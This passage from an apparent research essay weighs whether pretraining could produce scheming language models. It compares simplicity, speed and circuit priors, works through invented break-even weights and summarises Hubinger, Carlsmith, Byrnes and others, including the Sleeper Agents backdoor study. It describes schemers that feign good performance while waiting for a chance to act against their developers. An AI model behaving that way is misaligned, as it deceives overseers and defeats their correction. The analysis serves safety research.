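The two methods can also give different results for a network. The volume around Pythia shrank at the rate expected if there were no flat directions at all, whereas measured coefficients are always lower than N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference arises because they required the network to keep nearly the same outputs, which is stricter than keeping the loss low, and because they measured volume using the initialization distribution, which gives little weight to settings far out along a flat direction. Whether to compare outputs or loss matters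 a great deal for the counting argument, because a region of low loss could contain both ordinary and instrumental predictors, and its total volume wouldn't show how much belongs to each.

### Which of two goals an agent learns

A few experiments come closer to measuring goals by training a system where two aims fit equally well, then testing it where they lead to different behavior. The best known is the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, already mentioned, in which game-playing agents learned to go right instead of going to the coin. When the coin was moved, the agents could still play well, but they ran past it.

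The experiment measures a bias in the behaviour of agents trained on reward. An agent that always runs right may be trying to reach the end of the level, or it may just have a habit of running right. Either could be true without the agent knowing that it is in training.

The remedy, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels, was also a strong correction. If the coin moves in 2% of levels, an agent that ignores the coin can fail in up to one level in 50. That is up to 20 million times the failure rate of a predictor that predicts poorly in one context per billion.

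The nearest equivalent for next-token prediction comes from Reizinger and colleagues, whose small language model often kept the numbers of a's and b's equal even on prompts that never occurred in training. This shows which of several rules the model carried over to new inputs, but following a rule about letters doesn't require a goal.

None of these experiments compares a prediction goal with a goal about outcomes in the world. Most compare functions, often in networks that sort inputs into two classes, and CoinRun compares two ways of behaving in a game. Pythia 31M is a base model, but the estimate of its prior weight covers only its actual behaviour, and there is no estimate for an instrumental predictor to compare it with. A model that small probably couldn't be an instrumental predictor anyway, since Byrnes accepts that the smallest version of GPT-2 couldn't scheme, and that model had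 about four times as many parameters.

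## How simplicity and speed would weight the competing goals

Nobody has measured how much prior weight real networks give to prediction goals and to world-outcome goals. Hubinger and others reason about idealized priors instead. Some of these priors lower a goal's weight for each bit needed to specify it, and others for each step of computation needed to pursue it. An invented example with specific weights shows what such a prior would have to be like for world-outcome goals to outweigh prediction goals.

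### A break-even case

Suppose four prediction goals fit the training text, and each has a prior weight of 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. Their total weight is 4 × 2^−10 = 2^−8. Suppose also that about a million world-outcome goals (2^20) would lead a network to predict equally well in training, so only the prior weights in the general formula separate the two classes. The result then depends on how much each world-outcome goal weighs:

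| Weight of each world-outcome goal | Total for all 2^20 of them | Total for the four prediction goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−32 | 2^−12 | 2^−8 | Prediction goals win by 16 to 1 |
| 2^−28 | 2^−8 | 2^−8 | Even |
| 2^−26 | 2^−6 | 2^−8 | World-outcome goals win by 4 to 1 |

World-outcome goals outnumber prediction goals by 262,144 (2^18) to 1 in every row, so the count alone does not determine which group gets more weight. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit in a goal's specification halves its weight, so the larger count offsets exactly 18 extra bits per goal. World-outcome goals get more total weight if each takes fewer than 18 bits more to specify than a prediction goal, and less if each takes more than that.

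Real gaps are probably much wider than those in the table. In the comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a reader asked how the odds would change if training pushed two or four times as hard against deception. Hubinger answered that a factor of two or four is only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if deceptive and non-deceptive models were that close, in either direction, under almost any training method.

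In the talk, Hubinger compares only the simplest goal of each kind, because he thinks this approximates a simplicity prior well. This method would give the wrong answer in the last row of the table, where a single prediction goal is 65,536 times as likely as a single world-outcome goal, but the world-outcome goals are more likely as a group. The approximation works better when the specifications differ in length. With one goal of 26 bits, one of 27, one of 28 and so on, all of them together would weigh at most twice as much as the simplest.

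### The total weight of long specifications

We can picture a simplicity prior as a machine that flips a coin for each bit until it has a complete specification. A specification's weight is the probability that the machine produces it, which is 1 in 2^10 for a 10-bit specification. The machine stops as soon as a specification is complete, so no complete specification can be the beginning of another, and no series of flips can produce two of them. The weights therefore can't add up to more than 1, however many specifications there are.

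The same reasoning limits the total weight of any group of specifications that begin with the same bits. Suppose every world-outcome goal starts with the same 12 bits, which set up the machinery for planning on the network's own behalf. The machine produces those 12 bits once in 4,096 tries on average, so the group's total weight is at most 2^−12.

The first row of the table is an example. Of each goal's 32 bits, 20 distinguish it from a million others and 12 are shared. In the last row the shared part is only 6 bits, so the total is 2^−6. The number of goals cancels out of both totals, as it did in the comparison of parameter settings.

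The number of goals would matter again if the weight on each goal fell more slowly with complexity than the number of goals rose. This happens with functions in small networks whose initial parameters are widely spread, where complex functions together have most of the total weight.

But the total can't keep growing forever under any prior. At most 1,024 goals can have a weight of 2^−10 or more, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. If the list of goals is infinite, specifications beyond some length must therefore be very improbable. Carlsmith notes that this makes a preference for shorter programs less informative than it sounds, since every prior has that preference in the long run. For example, a prior could favour million-bit goals over ten-bit ones and decline only after that.

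### Counting and simplicity as one quantity

Some critics of the counting argument answer that training favours simple goals, which would make the length of the list irrelevant. Byrnes replies that picking any goal at random is itself simple, since his unfinished specification, "the goal is", is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". Adding up the weights of all the completed specifications gives the same answer as weighing the unfinished one. In the first row of the table, for example, 2^20 × 2^−32 = 2^−12.

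Byrnes is right about the equivalence, but it makes counting redundant, because the length of the opening already determines the total.

Carlsmith warns against a related confusion, which he calls trivial simplicity. If any of a thousand people could be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" has a probability of about a half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several. Calling the first hypothesis "simpler" in this sense just means that it is more probable. Saying that SGD tends to produce schemers because schemers are simple in this sense only repeats the conclusion. The claim that the algorithm inside a particular schemer is simple is separate and substantive.

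Carlsmith does see one way the variety of goals could favor schemers. Since so many goals would motivate scheming, a procedure that looks for simple goals has more to choose from among schemers than among other models. But then the simplest goal matters most, which has an odd implication. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce a network with that goal, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. Byrnes accepts something close to this. His example of a simplest goal is "blackness," which he thinks would obviously be a terrible goal.

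Carlsmith is sceptical. Most stories about schemers give them a goal connected with their training, such as getting gold coins for a model that was collecting them. Perhaps whatever is prominent in training is also simple to adopt as a goal. But that would favour the training objective too, since hardly anything is as constantly relevant as the next token to a network that only predicts text.

A strong preference for simple goals also weakens a schemer's motive to predict well, because predicting well doesn't protect its goal if SGD keeps simplifying that goal anyway. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that a model might reason about logic instead of cause and effect. It would think that it might be the model training favours, and that it should therefore make sure it also has a low loss. Carlsmith doubts that this works for a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest available, because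 that model already knows training doesn't favour it.

### How simple the prediction goal is

Hubinger and colleagues measure a goal's complexity by how many bits it takes to describe once a network has the world model every good predictor needs. A prediction goal then adds only the instruction to minimize the loss, which they think "should be almost trivial to encode". They conclude that the prediction goal is about as simple as the simplest possible long-term goal.

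Prediction goals could be as simple as the simplest world-outcome goal and still have less total weight than world-outcome goals. If the simplest world-outcome goal also took 10 bits, it would weigh 2^−10, a quarter of the total for the four prediction goals, and every other world-outcome goal would add to that. Equal simplicity does remove the advantage that a deceptive network has when the target is as complicated as human preferences.

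Robert Kirk, in a comment on Hubinger's talk, doubted that deception has this advantage even for complicated targets. A deceptive network must understand the training objective and have some way to refer to it, or it couldn't plan to do well on it. An honest network could use that same reference as its goal, with about the same complexity. In the talk, Hubinger answered a similar question by saying that the deceptive network doesn't need to keep the objective in its weights, because it can derive it afresh each time, which takes computation but no storage. This saves very little storage when the objective is as short as "predict accurately".

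Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer needs the concept anyway to understand its training. The goal only adds the parameters needed to direct the network at a concept it already has. If a network had 2^50 concepts, it could give each one a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest goal over an average one would save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

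The effect of a 50-bit saving depends on whether training favours simple goals for their own sake. If it does, as in a simplicity prior, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, which can be decisive. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, the saving is negligible, and Carlsmith is right to call differences of this size very small.

### The camera problem

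An instruction to predict accurately must also specify what to predict. Hubinger and colleagues call this specification a camera, meaning any rule that turns a state of the world into data. For example, a predictor's camera might output whatever appears on certain websites. The camera has to cover cases that never came up in training, such as a world with several possible sources of text or one with no people left to collect any.

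The simplest option may be not to specify a particular camera. A general inductor considers every data stream in the world that could be the source of its input and weights each by how well it fits. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous because some of those streams could come from simulations run to manipulate the predictor. To exclude simulated sources, a network has to store information about which physical sources count.

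Hubinger and colleagues' argument partly counts against their own position here, because a deceptive network doesn't need to store any rule about the source of its data. It can work out which answer would bring it the most power and give that. They worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be the shortest way to describe a camera that looks good. But a deceptive network also needs a camera of its own. For example, one whose goal is paperclips needs some rule for counting them in any possible world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to depend mainly on which cameras are simpler, and they suggest that developers collect data as straightforwardly as possible.

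We can add the camera to the break-even case. Suppose describing the source takes 8 more bits. If only one setting of those bits fits the training text, the weight of each prediction goal drops to 2^−18, and the total for all four drops to 2^−16. Even the lightest world-outcome goals in the table would then outweigh them 16 to 1. But if all 256 settings fit the text, there are 1,024 prediction goals with a weight of 2^−18 each, and their total is still 2^−8.

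So a camera lowers the total for prediction goals only through details that the text determines. The text might determine which websites the developers used, but it can't determine what to predict in a world without people, and the network has a prediction goal whatever the answer is. The same is true of the rule for counting paperclips, which the text doesn't constrain at all. Much of the camera problem is therefore about which prediction goal a network gets. Hubinger and colleagues care a great deal about this because they want to use the predictor, but it has less effect on the odds between the two classes.

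A critic who debated these probabilities with Hubinger didn't accept that prediction is simple. The critic asked why "the data was scraped in exactly this way" should be simpler than "people rated these episodes in exactly this way", and doubted that models would form such precise views of their objective before they were wildly superhuman. Carlsmith is also confused about why prediction error should be importantly simpler than reward.

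These are good objections to treating prediction as a special case. A model has to store the details about scraping that the text does settle, but it may store them in its world model as ordinary facts, which an instrumental predictor would also need. The critic found other reasons for optimism about pretraining more plausible, namely that it encourages less situational awareness and less concern for the long term. If pretraining alone could produce systems that made all human experts obsolete, the critic would put the chance of deception arising during pretraining at perhaps 5%.

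### The cost of working out that one should predict

A network with a prediction goal can start predicting at once, while an instrumental predictor first has to work out that accurate prediction serves its goal. Carlsmith lists two more kinds of reasoning that a schemer might need: repeatedly checking whether the time has come to act, and looking for ways to undermine its developers in the meantime. An instrumental predictor in pretraining still has to do the checking, but it can skip reasoning about sabotage, since sabotage would make its predictions worse.

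Carlsmith estimates only the first kind of extra computation. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the network needs ten steps to decide to do well in training, and can't start on the task until it has decided, it uses about 0.1% of its computation on the decision. Even on his generous estimate of a million parameters per concept, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. He would be surprised if this saving outweighed the larger share of computation used on the decision.

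Carlsmith presents this as an initial and hazy calculation. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work and so lose no time. A model with some form of memory might also do the reasoning once and store the conclusion. But a stored conclusion takes up space just as a goal does, and he notes that SGD might keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. A text predictor that had stored "predict accurately" and no longer used any further goal would simply have a prediction goal.

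The savings from simplicity and speed are easier to compare in nats. Suppose that losing 0.1% of its computation raises a network's average loss by one millionth of a nat. Over 10 trillion tokens, that adds up to 10 million nats, whereas a goal that is 50 bits shorter gains only about 35 nats. If training followed Bayes' theorem exactly, speed would outweigh simplicity. But SGD isn't that exact, and a network with spare capacity might do the extra reasoning without predicting any worse. Carlsmith thinks both effects could be negligible compared with other factors, such as how early the developers stop training. Byrnes grants that speed is evidence against scheming but says the evidence might be infinitesimal.

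In the break-even case, the speed penalty is the same for every world-outcome goal. Suppose each one weighs 2^−26 before we consider speed, and the penalty for the extra reasoning is 6 bits. Each then weighs 2^−32, and world-outcome goals go from being favored 4 to 1 to being disfavored 16 to 1.

Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed counts against deceptive models, but he doesn't expect it to prevent deception, because a strong preference for speed makes networks generalize badly. His evidence is that, among translation networks of different sizes, the smallest that fitted the training data almost perfectly had the worst loss on new data, and larger ones did better. He infers that real data follow rules that are simple rather than fast to compute, and that developers who want good generalization will move towards simplicity. Carlsmith reports Rohin Shah's objection that current models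 don't fit their training data perfectly, so a result about the smallest network that does may tell us little about pretraining.

This view of scale may explain why Hubinger, in the comments on his talk, gave a rough probability of about 70% that deception would eventually appear if developers kept scaling up GPT-style language models without limit. He later gave 5–10% for pretraining, but that estimate isn't about unlimited scaling.

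Hubinger has also cited an experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, as evidence that training doesn't remove deceptive reasoning just because it wastes effort. *Sleeper Agents* trained a hidden bad behaviour into language models and then put them through safety training. According to Hubinger, the deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but not in large ones. Turner objected that reasoning which developers train directly may be much harder to remove than reasoning a network arrives at because of some other goal. That objection is even stronger for a base model, because nobody has trained deception into it and the question is whether deception would arise at all.

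### Universal and circuit priors

The universal prior is the best-known simplicity prior. It gives each program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, which is the chance that random bits fed to a general-purpose computer would spell out that program. The probability of a text is the total weight of all the programs that print it. No procedure can calculate these probabilities in general, because none can always tell whether a running program will ever finish. The probabilities also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes each program's length by at most a constant, which theorists often ignore. But Carlsmith isn't sure when such constants matter, and in the break-even case 6 bits are enough to reverse the result.

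The priors in this debate charge for different things:

| Prior | What gets more weight | Cost of extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | Short programs, however long they run | Only the bits needed to describe it |
| Speed prior | Programs that finish quickly | Running time |
| Circuit prior | Circuits with few components | More components |
| Prior of a fixed-size network | Functions that many settings of the weights compute | Fewer free weights, and less capacity for prediction |

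Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the universal prior favours manipulative predictors, and Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The prior doesn't penalize long running times, so a short program might predict our data by simulating an entire universe with simple laws. Intelligent beings could evolve there, realize that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior, and arrange for their own universe to output correct predictions until a false one would serve them. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify such a universe, while any program that fits everything we know when we make an important decision would need at least a million. The plan to deceive adds nothing to the program's length, because the beings think of it themselves. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the difficulty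 that nothing inside a computable universe could use an uncomputable prior, or simulate anyone who did. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he used to, but still has many reservations. Belrose may accept the conclusion about the universal prior, and treats it as a reason not to model machine learning with that prior.

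Christiano was more hopeful about circuits. If a circuit contains an agent that decides whether to predict well, we could replace the computation behind that decision with the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide otherwise. He therefore suspected that the smallest circuit for a task wouldn't be deceptive, though he left this as an open problem.

Hubinger's 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives a counterexample. Suppose the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks searches for a good policy for each task and then runs it, and suppose the search finds a deceptive policy for one of them. If we combine the whole set into a single task, the smallest circuit for it contains that search and so sometimes behaves deceptively. The policies it finds don't have to be small, even though the circuit is.

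A commenter replied that the smallest circuit wouldn't search at all. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution down, and that a circuit with the right rules built in would skip the search. Hubinger answered that built-in solutions take up more room with every task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For example, it is hard to see how a stored list of answers could beat gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed about lists but still expected good direct methods to beat general search.

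Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use anything specific to deception and would work equally well for any other property of a policy. All the evidence for deception therefore has to come from the assumption that a fast search would find a deceptive policy for some task.

The counterexample is somewhat relevant to text prediction, since language models learn new tasks from examples in their prompts. But a deceptive policy that a network finds while working on one prompt doesn't explain why the network predicts text accurately everywhere else. The counterexample shows at most that a preference for small circuits doesn't guarantee safety. Hubinger later said he had once thought a circuit prior might rule out deception but no longer thought so.

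### The prior that training uses

Belrose objected that deep learning doesn't search over programs or circuits of different lengths. SGD adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, so she considers universal, speed and circuit priors inapplicable. Hubinger replied that restricting these priors to algorithms of a fixed size is trivial, and that he usually does so. Belrose asked him for an example, since she couldn't see how all the programs in the universal prior could have the same length.

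The earlier comparison of a line with eight memorizing functions is a simple example. Every program was a string of exactly 10 bits, but 64 strings produced the line and only 2 produced each memorizing function, because the line left more bits free. Hubinger is therefore right on the narrow point that a fixed size doesn't remove the preference for short specifications. But the example works only because the machine ignores any bits it doesn't need. How closely a real network resembles such a machine depends on its architecture, and Belrose objects that Hubinger's priors don't describe real architectures.

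Hubinger called the universal prior "clearly egregiously wrong" about neural networks in some respects, but said he uses it because it captures some important facts about how they generalize. He compared a formal model to a proof checker, which can find a mistake in the reasoning but can't establish whether the assumptions are true. Belrose thinks using an obviously incorrect formalism is much worse than using none.

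The break-even case supports Hubinger's modest claim for formal models. It shows that we can't infer a high probability from a count of a million goals alone, whatever we believe about networks. But its weights of 2^−10, 2^−26 and 2^−32 are invented, and a description length in some programming language can't give us the real ones.
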